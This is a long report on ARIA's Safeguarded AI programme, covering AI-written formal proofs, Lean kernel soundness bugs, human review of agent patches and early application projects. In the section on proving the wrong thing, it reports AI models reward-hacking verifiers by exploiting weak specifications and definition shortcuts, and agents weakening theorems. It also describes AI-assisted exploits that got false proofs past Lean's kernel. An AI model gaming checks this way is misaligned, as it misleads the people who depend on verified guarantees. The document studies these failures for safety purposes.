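*Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, February 2026) describes a much harder test. Stérin and Yannick Forster used an existing proof of how long a four-state Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer, can run before it stops. The proof contains 260 lemmas, or intermediate results. Given only a prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of them, and 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. The model may have seen the originals in training, but it can't have copied its shorter proofs from them word for word.

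Other results from 2026 are less impressive. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested whether three older models could produce C functions that the verifier VeriFast would accept. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 outputs, and the models did very badly where the proof needed complex reasoning. They did better when people supplied the intended behaviour as a formal specification. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* charts scores up to April 2026 and finds that leading models still passed tests far more often than they could prove their code correct. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

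Organising the search for a proof better can raise the success rate without a better model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a system that splits a Lean proof into smaller goals, returns the checker's error messages and repairs failed attempts. It raised the same language model's success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%. It also solved 7 of 42 problems from the VERINA benchmark that earlier attempts had failed to solve.

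But results were weak when Tan moved to tasks from a cryptographic library that the messaging service Signal uses. Many of the best scores come from small, self-contained problems, but ARIA's teams have to verify whole components, where a proof about one function may depend on hundreds of definitions elsewhere.

### The work that remains for people

Stérin's experiment also shows how much a person can contribute before the search begins. Once someone has said that the trolley never goes beyond 2 metres, only a calculation remains. Similarly, the people who divided the Turing-machine proof into 260 lemmas had already worked out its structure. AI is taking over some of this work. Tan's system chooses its own intermediate goals, and he reports that another system, Aristotle, has proved open mathematical problems independently. Choosing lemmas is therefore probably a temporary job for people,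 at least where the checker can confirm that the lemmas fit together.

Deciding when to give up is harder to automate. If an engineer asks an AI system to prove that the trolley is safe in gusts of 1.6 metres, it may search indefinitely, treating every failure as a reason to try a cleverer method. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes cases of this kind from a project that used AI agents to formalise statistical theory in Lean. The agents failed to catch three false statements in several rounds of their own checks. They kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing more drastic rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples.

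The researchers recommend that people review every statement before an AI tries to prove it, and recheck the statement if a gap in the proof won't close. This is sensible advice for ARIA's agents, but people may not have time to review every statement. A false assumption is more dangerous than a false lemma, because the agents can use an assumption without proving it, whereas they won't find a valid proof of a false lemma.

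Proofs also need maintenance. A small change to a program can break its proof, even if the new version is correct, and so can a change to the proof assistant. Version 4.34.0 of Lean (2026), released in September, changed how the system handles text internally, so some proofs that relied on the old behaviour need an extra step. AI can often make such repairs, and the checker will reject an invalid proof. But an agent may weaken the theorem because that is easier than repairing the proof, so somebody has to confirm that the new version still proves the same thing.

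### Proving the wrong thing

Dalrymple hopes to get a training signal for AI systems from the *kernel*, the small core of a proof assistant that checks finished proofs. He told ARIA that its feedback would be much harder for AI systems to "reward hack", which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

Tan tested almost exactly this by training a small language model on 618 programming tasks in Dafny and evaluating it on 265 others. The model earned a full point for a verified program and a tenth of a point for one that compiled but didn't verify. Software blocked obvious cheating, such as changing the specification or telling Dafny to skip the proof. Over about 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average score on the held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%.

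Tan then read some of the solutions. One task asked for a calculation about packing cowbells, but its formal specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model's program always returned 0. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a function that calculated the area, so the model's program called that function. Dafny correctly accepted both programs, because they met their specifications.

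The experiment shows that training against a proof checker can teach an AI to exploit weak specifications, but Tan inspected only five tasks closely, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. He had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks and removed those with poor, revealing or trivial specifications, which left 1,149 of the wider benchmark's 2,334 tasks. Scores fell sharply. When he also let the model revise its work using the verifier's messages, training raised its pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. This smaller gain is probably closer to a real improvement in skill.

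Similar problems affect Lean. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents got 34 of 71 tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* found faults in 81 of the 161 reference entries of the CLEVER benchmark. In two of them, an AI agent proved that its own specification was equivalent to the reference one, and the checker accepted the proof, although no program could satisfy either specification on every input.

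Lean can list the axioms that a proof relies on, which exposes an unsupported assumption. It can't check whether a definition means what its author intended. So although it is hard to get an invalid proof past a kernel, a valid proof can still fail the task if it uses a definition that doesn't match the author's intent.

### When the checker is wrong

Most of the failures above did not affect the checker itself. But a checker is also software, and people have found bugs both in the kernel and in the tools around it. A *soundness bug* lets somebody prove a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that one such proof is enough to make the whole system unreliable, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

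The tools around Lean's kernel are easier to exploit than the kernel itself. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a command in older versions of Lean that could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had verified. Another command accepts the result of compiled code, so the proof depends on the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and known compiler bugs have led to proofs of contradictions. The paper recommends the strictest available checking when AI developers use proofs as a training reward. Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. It forbids risky commands and accepts only a short list of axioms.

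In the summer of 2026, people using AI also found several ways to get the kernel to accept false proofs. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. Comparator already protected against that bug. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers say they had a fix ready an hour after his report (quoted in skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

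A proof exploiting this second bug could pass even comparator. An independent checker called nanoda didn't share the bug, but Lean's developers warned that a single proof could exploit one fault in the kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. Kumar had demonstrated this with a bug that nanoda's developers had only just fixed.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction in Lean. Lean's developers fixed all three in September. Nanoda also accepted one of these bogus proofs. Another worked by overflowing a counter that Lean uses to manage memory, which requires a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

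It is still hard to get a false proof past a kernel. All three of Selsam's exploits needed deliberately constructed input, and an AI that is just bad at mathematics would be very unlikely to produce such input. Lean's developers say that these bugs don't matter for people who only check their own work, but do matter for proofs from untrusted sources, which Safeguarded AI proposes to accept. Ammann writes in the cybersecurity call that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", but this holds only as long as the AI can't find a flaw in the checker before the checker's defenders do.

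Using several checkers reduces the risk. Lean lists independent kernels written by different programmers in different languages, and if one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug. A specification is much harder to check because there may be nothing to compare it with. There is also an unambiguous test for a soundness bug, since nobody disputes that a contradiction is false, and developers can fix the bug for everyone at once.

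The software that runs a verified program can also have bugs that no proof covers. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* reported two that affected a verified compression library, one in Lean's supporting software and one in a part of the library that read archive files. Ammann's call lists the proof infrastructure among the things teams might verify.

Because of the wider risk, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* offers a bet that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated proof of an apparently important result, and that the proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement would count as a win, which is reasonable, since both would mislead users.

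ARIA may find its own checker harder to secure than Lean's. Ammann wants a checker that is fast enough for many agents to use in parallel and that handles new languages for continuous and uncertain systems. It will have had far less scrutiny than Lean's kernel, which mathematicians have used for years. A team could use the fast checker during the search and recheck the proof with an older, slower one before deployment, but somebody would first have to translate the proof correctly into a form the older checker accepts.

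## Reviewing what the AI agents produce

Dalrymple wanted people to audit every change to the world model and the specification. In the second thesis, fleets of agents write those changes, so people need help deciding what to read and judging whether it is right.

### What a reviewer does with one patch

Suppose AI agents maintain a model of a national vaccine supply network. After a strike, the people in charge raised the longest delivery time at one depot from four days to six, and the depot began keeping 600 doses in stock instead of 400. A few months later, an agent proposes going back to four days, which would free 200 doses for other depots.

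The reviewer has to notice that this patch matters. It changes one digit, but it removes a possibility that the safety proof used to cover. She can then look at sample runs. If the software replays the strike with 400 doses in stock, the depot runs out two days before the lorry arrives. A replay of an ordinary month would show no problem, so she also needs to know how the software chose the runs.

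Next she asks where the four came from. *Provenance* is the record of who or what made a choice, and on what evidence. Here it might show that the agent took the four from the longest delivery of the past three months, when nobody was on strike. She rejects the patch and records the reason so another agent doesn't propose the same change next week. This might take six minutes if the interface shows her the replay and the record, and most of a morning if she has to search the delivery logs herself.

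### Four hundred patches a day

If the agents write 400 patches a day and each takes 6 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 40 hours, which is full-time work for five people reading 80 patches each. If the agents write ten times as many patches, the network needs fifty reviewers, or an interface that can safely send people only one patch in ten.

Some filtering can be safe. A patch that only loosens the world model, for example by raising the longest delivery time from six days to seven, can't hide a danger that the old model covered, because any proof about the new model also holds for the old one. Software can sometimes prove that a patch does only this, and could then accept it without a reviewer. The same goes for a patch that only makes the specification stricter. If such a patch is mistaken, a proof fails or a depot fills up with unnecessary stock, and somebody will notice. But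 agents usually improve a model by making it more precise, which means ruling out possibilities, so it seems unlikely that nine patches in ten would qualify.

For the rest, the interface has to estimate which patches matter, probably with the help of AI. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake about leap years, in every run. For bugs that only someone who knew the field would recognise, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. One function interpolated a rate by the wrong method, but in all five reviews the AI flagged an assumption about sorting instead and declared the code correct.

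These experiments used only five functions each, but the results suggest a problem with using AI to choose what people read. The AI would be better at finding errors that any good programmer could spot than errors that only the depot's manager could spot.

### What ARIA asked teams to build

In February 2025 ARIA offered £14.2m to three to six teams for two kinds of work. Interface teams would have 30 months to build what people see, and backend teams would have 27 months to build the database and checking software behind it. Ammann added to the list of interface functions in the second thesis.

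| Function | February 2025 call | Second thesis, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Experts write models and specifications with AI assistants | Teams also plan research, and move between plain language, diagrams and formal text |
| Elicitation | Diverse stakeholders contribute to specifications | Includes knowledge that is tacit or spread across several parties |
| Auditing | Experts review models, proven guarantees and sample runs | Software also brings up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions |
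| Following fast-moving work | Not listed | Software directs people's attention and shows where choices came from |
| Revision | After counterexamples or shortfalls | Whenever the team learns more |
| Run-time monitoring | Compare incoming data with the model | The same |

The addition about fast-moving work reflects the change from single assistants to large groups of agents. An expert who writes a model with one assistant remembers why they chose a value such as six days, but someone who supervises hundreds of agents never knew the reason and has to be able to look it up.

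The backend should remove some errors before a person sees them. For instance, type-checking can reject a patch that adds a number of doses to a number of days. ARIA also asked for cryptography to prevent tampering and for a flexible permission system, which could let an agent edit delivery times but not the definition of harm.

ARIA planned to start the projects in June 2025 and make a go/no-go decision about each team after 12 months. To pass, an interface team had to show that it could identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. A backend team had to show that it could work out what the theory teams needed from the software. ARIA did not report the outcome in an interview with an interface team on 25 June 2026, or on its programme page that August.

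The interface work has probably continued. In May 2026 Ammann described the tooling strand as fully funded, and when she took over, ARIA announced that the tooling teams' contracts and funding would not change. Less is public about the backend. The August page lists the 22 theory projects but no interface or backend teams. It marks seven of the projects as closed, including Kammar's on the core representation, though they may simply have finished.

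### HASH and CatColab

The lead team for interfaces is HASH, a company that has built software for combining an organisation's data since 2019. Its interface project is called UHURA. HASH's related tools include Petrinaut, which lets people edit and simulate Petri nets in a web browser, and Brunch, which people and AI agents use to write and audit formal documents together. Its database, hgres, records where its data came from and tracks more than one kind of time, so a reviewer could look up both when the six-day limit applied and when somebody entered it. HASH had been developing much of this technology for years, so not all of it came from ARIA's grant.

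In ARIA's June interview, *HASH* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, said the hard part was finding the right level of abstraction. A supply chain that looks like ten steps may really have fifty, with twenty branches and several rules for emergencies, and different users need to see different amounts of this detail. The designer's choice affects what a reviewer can find, because a manager who sees only the ten-step version may never learn that an agent has changed what happens in a strike. If she sees all fifty steps for every patch, she won't finish reviewing them in six minutes.

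CatColab, a web application for building models jointly, gives a more concrete idea of what a reviewer might see. It comes from the Topos Institute, whose British arm leads one of the programme's theory projects, and Ammann lists it as further reading. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) describes each model as a formal object and the picture on the screen as one view of it. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) announced that users could now join *stock-flow diagrams*, which show how quantities build up and move. For example, one team could draw deliveries to a depot and another the clinics' orders, with the two diagrams sharing a box labelled "doses at the depot".

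A reviewer can see that connection at once, but she still has to check whether both teams meant the same thing by it. If one team counts every dose on the shelf and the other counts only doses that have stayed cold, the combined model may overstate how many usable doses clinics will get. Ciaran Morinan, HASH's chief technology officer, told ARIA that even his colleagues on the programme could take a while to discover that they meant different things by "model" or "specification". HASH's SemType, a public registry of definitions for people and AI agents to share, could help if the teams use it and define their terms narrowly enough.

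CatColab is still experimental, and its developers tell users in the *CatColab* project notes not to store anything critical or sensitive in it. In July 2026, Cuffaro was working on how to connect it to software that simulates physical systems (*More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, 2026).

### Can people tell whether a requirement is safe?

Researchers often call formal specifications "interpretable" because every symbol has an exact meaning. *Temporal logic*, for example, is a family of formal languages for stating what must be true and when, such as "the lorry arrives at some point within four days". In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and found none that had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

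Siu and colleagues then ran the test themselves with 62 adults. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, along with a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether blue could lose or whether no plan could meet the specification. Each specification took the form of a formula, an English version or a decision tree.

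On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Since half of the specifications were valid, someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%. Participants did well on valid specifications, but when blue could lose they were wrong more than half the time. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor would make the same mistake if she confirmed that the depot copes with a four-day delivery and never checked a six-day one.

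Translating the formulas into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English versions. The 13 people who knew formal methods well tended to score higher, but they were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The task is close to the one ARIA's auditors face, because both require judging everything a specification allows, not just one example. The participants were less like the auditors, since most had little or no training in formal methods, they had only just learned the game, and no software searched for counterexamples for them. On the other hand, none of the specifications had more than 49 symbols, far fewer than a supply network would need. Siu and colleagues did not claim that their figures would apply to real robots.

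A depot manager's experience should help her review the model, but it could also mislead her. Siu and colleagues describe research by Rick Vinter in which trained computer scientists read specifications in Z, a formal language. When a specification referred to real things, the computer scientists tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. A manager who knows that lorries never leave on Sundays may assume the model contains this rule.

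#### Making people construct examples

ARIA wants auditors to use sample runs, and Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested a version of that idea in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. They gave 55 people a similar game and asked each to judge ten specifications as valid or invalid. A control group just answered. The other two groups had to steer the blue player along three winning routes that met the specification before answering "valid", or a losing one before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked that each route obeyed the specification.

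Overall accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. This doesn't show that people had improved since the earlier experiment, because they now chose between two answers instead of three, so a guess was more likely to be right. The scoring also counted against the group with software feedback. Anyone who failed three times in a row to produce a legal route could give up and guess, and the researchers marked every such guess wrong.

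The result is discouraging for an interface that only lets people explore. The participants had to find the losing route themselves, and finding three winning routes doesn't show whether the fourth also wins. The result is less relevant to software that finds the losing route and shows it to them, which is closer to what Ammann wants.

#### Reading and writing formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) is more encouraging for the programme. It studied linear temporal logic, a widely used temporal logic that describes sequences of states. It surveyed three classes of university students, with 90, 57 and 11 participants, and 29 researchers who already knew the logic. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether particular sequences satisfied a formula. They made the most errors when writing formulas, so if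 AI writes the formulas and people read them, people at least have the easier task.

People still misread formulas. In one question about a panel of lights, the formula was "Red", with no word such as "always" or "eventually" attached, so it meant only that the red light is on at the start. A reader who adds "eventually" will wrongly accept a sequence in which the light comes on only later. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. Greenman and colleagues began the project after a roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to the logic and the audience didn't notice, although some of them knew the logic.

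These formulas were much shorter than a real specification, and participants only had to say what a formula meant. An auditor also has to judge whether it is what people wanted. Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed the data on sequences. People had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

### Judging what AI has written

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the experiment most like reviewing a patch. Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with a description and an *assertion*, a line of code that checks the function's result. Language models had written the assertions, and half were wrong. The programmers judged whether each assertion was correct and how completely it described what the function should do.

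The faults can be subtle. In one of the paper's examples, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion compares pairs of numbers but skips any pair with equal values, when it should only skip comparing a number with itself. For the list 5, 5 and a threshold of 1, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion fails. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false.

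The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. They were somewhat better at telling strong assertions from weak ones. Their ratings of completeness had a small but significant correlation with the number of bugs an assertion could catch. When ten more developers thought aloud as they worked, many compared the assertion with the description clause by clause, which makes it easy to accept a clause that sounds right.

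Explanations in plain English did not help overall. Programmers made less accurate judgments with poor explanations than with good ones, and were more confident with poor explanations than with none. An interface that asks an AI to explain its own patch could therefore make the review worse. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models probably write better explanations, but reviewers still need a way to recognise bad ones.

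The programmers had an easier job than ARIA's reviewers in one respect, because they could compare the assertion with a working function. The depot's reviewer has no complete description of the real world to check against. The pace was similar, at about five minutes per item. Participants in a pilot began to lose attention after ten items, but the reviewers in the supply network have to read 80 patches a day. Professionals with a stake in the result might stay attentive longer than volunteers in an online survey, but it would be hard to do so for eight times as long.

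If these rates carried over to the supply network, the reviewers, rather than the filter, would be the weakest part of the system. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 daily patches are harmful, and the filter includes 36 of them in the 400 it sends to reviewers. Reviewers who recognise 49% of those would stop about 18, so 22 of the 40 would get through. If fifty reviewers read all 4,000 patches and recognised harmful ones at the same rate, about 20 would still get through. If reviewers instead recognised 90% of the harmful patches the filter sent them, only about 8 would get through.

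The reviewers would also reject about 95 of the 364 sound patches they saw, so somebody would have to separate the 18 justified rejections from these. The programme's actual reviewers could do better, because they would have counterexamples and provenance. They could also do worse, because half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, whereas someone who sees hundreds of sound patches a day may come to expect the next one to be sound.

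#### When AI helps with the review

An AI assistant could check the patch first and tell the reviewer what to look at. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study that tried this with expert developers. The AI-written reviews drew their attention to different parts of the code. They found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and they did not save time or feel more confident. As in the programme, experts were reviewing with AI help, though they were looking for bugs in code, not for false assumptions about the world. The study is also direct evidence about steering people's attention, which is one of the main things Ammann wants from an interface.

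AI more clearly helps with drafting. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students completed 42 verification tasks in Dafny, using an AI tool for half of them. They succeeded more often and worked faster with the tool. But the tasks came with tests that only a correct specification would pass, so the students could check whether they had finished. The depot's reviewer has no such tests, and she has more to read when drafting is faster.

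### What user reviews miss

ARIA's 2025 call defined success for the interface teams by user reviews, in which other teams in the programme would rate the relevance, usefulness and performance of each feature. This is a sensible way to find out whether people will use an interface, but it doesn't measure whether they catch more errors with it. The experiments give several reasons to expect a difference between what people like and what helps them find errors. Participants preferred English to formulas without becoming more accurate, and bad explanations made programmers more confident. The raters are also researchers, many of them mathematicians, who may approve of an interface that a depot manager can't follow.

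Researchers in the field often make the same substitution. For *SpecSyn* (2026), a system that writes formal specifications for existing programs, 17 graduate students rated 70 pairs of code and specification from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each specification. They thought SpecSyn's specifications were clear and accurate. Their ratings are useful, but readers can't tell from a high rating whether the student checked carefully or missed a fault.

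ARIA could measure detection directly by adding known faults to a stream of real patches and counting how many of the faults reviewers catch, with and without the interface. The same test would show how many faults the filter never sent to a reviewer. The teams would have to invent faults that take a domain expert's knowledge to spot, because textbook mistakes would make both the filter and the reviewers look better than they are.

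Such a test could also compare ways of asking for a person's judgment. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, so that they can't just approve the one in front of them. They also suggest showing example runs beside each specification, and training people more like auditors, who practise finding where rules fail. A similar approach has already had some success in TiCoder, which asks developers about outputs instead of code.

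*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the same principle to temporal logic. A person who wants a robot to fetch and deliver objects labels sample runs as acceptable or not, and answers questions in plain language when she can. She never reads a formula. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, so the software can start with millions of candidates. This suits a manager who knows what she wants but can't write it formally. It helps her less if nobody has decided whether the run she is shown is acceptable, such as one in which the depot halves everyone's allocation during a strike.

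## What the first application projects asked of people

Researchers have mostly tested human reviewers on games and short pieces of code. ARIA planned to try its workflow on working physical systems, such as power networks and medicine deliveries. It began by paying people in those fields to write the models themselves.

### Seven criteria for choosing a domain

In the first thesis, Dalrymple listed seven criteria for an early application, and ARIA repeated them with small changes in its August 2024 call for application teams. Four of them favour fields that people already understand well enough to audit a model. The field must be known in principle, with settled science and measurable quantities. It must be predictable enough that a slightly wrong starting point doesn't ruin the forecast. It must offer versions of the same problem ranging from almost trivial to large enough to transform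 an industry. And people must already have some way of predicting or controlling it, even a rough or expensive one.

The range of sizes helps because people can check a small model by hand. An engineer can work out what should happen when one of three cables fails. If the model predicts something else, she has found a mistake she might never have noticed among three thousand cables. Some mistakes appear only at full size, though, such as two suppliers depending on the same port. People can also check a model of the existing method against that method's actual results. If about 30 homes a year lose power under a town's current methods and a model of those methods predicts 300, the model is probably wrong, and people can see this without following the equations.

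Dalrymple also wanted fields where unreliability is what stops companies from using AI, and where the benefits would be worth at least hundreds of millions of pounds a year. ARIA's call set the minimum at billions in total, which comes to much the same over a decade. The remaining criterion was that the data and language models should be free of systemic bias, or that the team should have a plan for dealing with it. In a footnote, Dalrymple warned that even a fully transparent model can encode bias in its parameters and structure in ways that are hard to notice.

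ARIA's list of candidate fields was broader than these criteria suggest. It included weather prediction, the standard example of a system sensitive to its starting conditions, and epidemiology, where frightened people may change their behaviour and so change the course of an outbreak. ARIA left out verified software, although it thought the field highly suitable, because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. Less than two years later, ARIA made cybersecurity the focus of the applications strand.

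### Writing the first models by hand

ARIA offered £5.4m for a first phase of 12 to 15 months, or about £600,000 for each of the nine teams it chose if split equally. It invited two kinds of applicant. Product developers would find out what customers needed, obtain data or simulators, design tests for predictive models and controllers, and look for a credible route to deployment. Organisations that already run such systems would not have to build anything, but they would supply data and explain their current operations to give the developers a baseline.

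The teams were to write their models and specifications by hand or find existing ones. AI tools would take over some of this work in a second phase, once other parts of the programme had built them. Dalrymple originally planned to fund applications last, but moved them earlier after commenters on his thesis worried that the tools might not suit any real user.

ARIA asked each team for a "curriculum" of test problems, ranging from simple to complex, to serve as benchmarks for the whole programme. These benchmarks could have been valuable, because researchers rarely have a good human-written model to compare with an AI's model. ARIA also promised to tailor the programme's AI systems to these problems. That would have helped the teams, but it would also have made good scores weaker evidence that the AI could model systems it hadn't been tailored to.

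ARIA would judge progress by the test problems, the team's understanding of customers and safety requirements, its access to data, its evaluation methods, its route to deployment and its fit with the emerging tools. A team could do well on all of these without a working controller.

### Energy, clinical trials and ageing structures

ARIA's programme page doesn't list the nine application teams, but several have described their own work. The projects below come from fields other than telecommunications, which was among ARIA's examples from the start.

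SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford, worked on electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Britain expects to connect millions of these devices to its grid over the next decade, and together they could offer as much flexibility as several large power stations. The Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that one central computer could not feasibly direct them all. An alternative is *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which many controllers learn by trial and error at the same time. Grid operators have not adopted it because it offers no safety guarantees. According to the University of Oxford, Thomas Morstyn supplied the expertise in power systems and Jakob Foerster the expertise in machine learning.

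A proof has to cover the controllers as a group, because each one can behave reasonably while their combined demand exceeds what a substation can supply. Suppose 60 electric cars share a substation that can spare 250 kW overnight. Each charger draws 7 kW, so up to 35 cars can charge at once. If every controller learns to charge when electricity becomes cheap at midnight, all 60 cars may start then and draw 420 kW.

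The limit of 250 kW is easy to write down, and engineers understand the physics behind it. They know less about how many drivers will plug in on a given night and how soon they will need their cars. Drivers' habits may average out over a large area, but controllers that respond to the same price can undo this by acting at the same moment. An auditor would have to check how the model represents the controllers as well as the drivers.

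ARIA funded Lindus Health, a company that runs clinical trials, to work with Nobuko Yoshida's computer science group at Oxford. Lindus Health (2025) said the project would design safe and reliable AI for planning trials. Clinical Trials Arena reported that the company was concerned that unreliable AI could make biased decisions or serious errors.

Some rules of trial design suit formal proof well. Designers usually accept at most a 5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective. If they test the results halfway through and again at the end, with the same 5% threshold each time, the chance rises to about 8%. A program could catch that mistake in a plan written by AI, but it could not prove that the drug won't harm the volunteers, because people run the trial partly to find that out. The auditors would need to keep the statistics of a trial, which are known in principle, apart from the biology,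 which may not be.

Mind Foundry, an AI company, worked with the engineering firm WSP on maintaining bridges, buildings and roads. Mind Foundry describes structures that are on average more than 50 years old, an age at which deterioration speeds up. Engineers understand corrosion and fatigue well in general, but an inspector may have trouble measuring how far rust has spread inside a particular concrete beam. This project is therefore a harder test of the measurement criterion than SAGEflex, because a substation's load is easy to meter.

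These announcements describe aims rather than results. They outline who would supply the expertise and what AI would do, but contain no formal models or measurements of whether experts could audit such models. The supply-chain project has published much more.

### SAILS and the medicine supply chain

SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply-chains) studied how companies make and deliver medicines. HASH, which also leads the programme's interface work, ran it with Oxford's Department of Computer Science. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) lists the processes the team was modelling, such as introducing new products, designing supply networks, deciding how much spare stock to keep, and dealing with shipments that get too hot or too cold.

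Leah Pickering brought experience from AstraZeneca, where she had managed distribution teams in markets including Britain, Russia and the Nordic countries and had worked on distributing the company's vaccine in Britain and the EU, according to HASH's *Leah Pickering*. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) reported that the team had interviewed more than 35 people by April 2025. By the end of the year, the team had held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. The main public account of the work is HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*.

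#### What the professionals knew and had not written down

Companies keep detailed records of what they decided but record much less about why. The interviewees described specialists who use spreadsheets to reconcile several computer systems and settle conflicts in meetings. These specialists usually don't write down how they weighed a risk or when they thought they could bend a rule.

Planners also correct their software by hand. They may know that it always forecasts too much demand in one country, that the Covid years have distorted its averages, or that nobody has yet entered a new tariff. Anyone who built a world model from the software's settings would copy numbers the planners know are wrong. A reviewer without the planners' experience would have little reason to object, since the numbers come from the company's official system.

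Supply chains therefore meet ARIA's criterion of being known in principle, but the knowledge is scattered, and some of it belongs to other companies. HASH found that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share data because of contracts, old technology or commercial secrecy. A delivery delay may then look random to everyone except the supplier who caused it.

The professionals disagreed about how far to take AI. Some companies wanted supply chains that detect a disruption and respond with little human help, while others had got as far as using AI to write up meetings. Many interviewees did not want full automation soon. They wanted to check, change and approve AI decisions before they took effect, but found that existing tools often made editing difficult or impossible. If they could not see the reasons for a recommendation, they repeated the analysis themselves, even when the AI had a low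 error rate, so using it added to their work.

A proof certificate might save planners some of that repetition, but they would still have to check the assumptions, including those that earlier planners had corrected by hand.

HASH argues that human approval and monitoring after the event are not enough if AI is to act at speed or scale. Whether that conflicts with what the interviewees wanted depends on the decision. Changing supplier takes months, so a manager has time to approve it. If a refrigerated lorry starts to warm up at three in the morning, the shipment may spoil before she can approve a response.

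The number of interviews makes these findings somewhat more credible, but HASH does not report how many people held each view. HASH sells software for organising scattered company knowledge, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies need to organise it.

#### From a planner's rule to a formal model

The Oxford researchers contributed three ways of formalising what the professionals said. Adrián Puerto Aubel works on Petri nets. David Parker is one of the creators of PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in formal models. Yoshida develops *session types*, which specify the order in which parts of a system may send each other messages. A session type could, for example, stop a warehouse from dispatching a batch before the quality department had released it.

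HASH describes the models in words, so the following net is a much simplified illustration. Each shipment is a token that moves between places called "in transit", "awaiting assessment", "cleared" and "delivered". When a shipment arrives, its token moves to "cleared" if every reading on its temperature logger was between 2 and 8°C. Otherwise the token moves to "awaiting assessment", and only a quality specialist can clear it. One of HASH's safety rules is that the system must never deliver a product that still needs an assessment. A program can confirm that the net obeys this rule by following every path through it.

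Suppose that 2% of shipments leave the permitted range and the logger misses one in 200 of these cases. One shipment in 10,000 then reaches a patient without the assessment it needed. The planner's rule was that this must never happen, and no AI controller can guarantee that with this equipment. A second logger would reduce the rate to one in two million, if the two fail independently. Somebody has to decide whether that is good enough and whether it is worth the money. The original rule was clear and sensible, but it didn't contain the number that a probabilistic specification needs.

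Another of HASH's rules is that the system must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a temperature problem. Suppose a delayed shipment has a 3% chance of spoiling if it stays on its lorry, but will arrive after the patients need it. An aeroplane would get it there in time, with a 4% chance of spoiling. The rule forbids the aeroplane, though many planners would probably want to use it. Reviewers could discover this disagreement by looking at sample runs, if one of the runs had a safer route that was too slow.

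HASH developed six possible uses in this way, each with a world model, data sources and safety criteria. The last column of the table lists decisions that the safety criteria leave open.

| Use | What AI would recommend | One proposed safety rule | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature control | Rerouting or pausing a shipment | Deliver nothing that still needs an assessment | What rate of missed problems is tolerable |
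| Moving production from laboratory to factory | Recipe settings for the new equipment | Stay within limits on temperature, heating rate, pressure and stirring speed | Whether limits from one vessel suit another |
| Managing suppliers | Auditing a supplier or moving orders elsewhere | Leave no quality issue unaddressed | What counts as addressing an issue |
| Planning production | Production rates and delivery times to plan for | Don't harm a more important product to help another | Which products matter more |
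| Planning capacity 5 to 10 years ahead | Opening, expanding or closing sites | Avoid significant shortfalls | Which possible futures to include |
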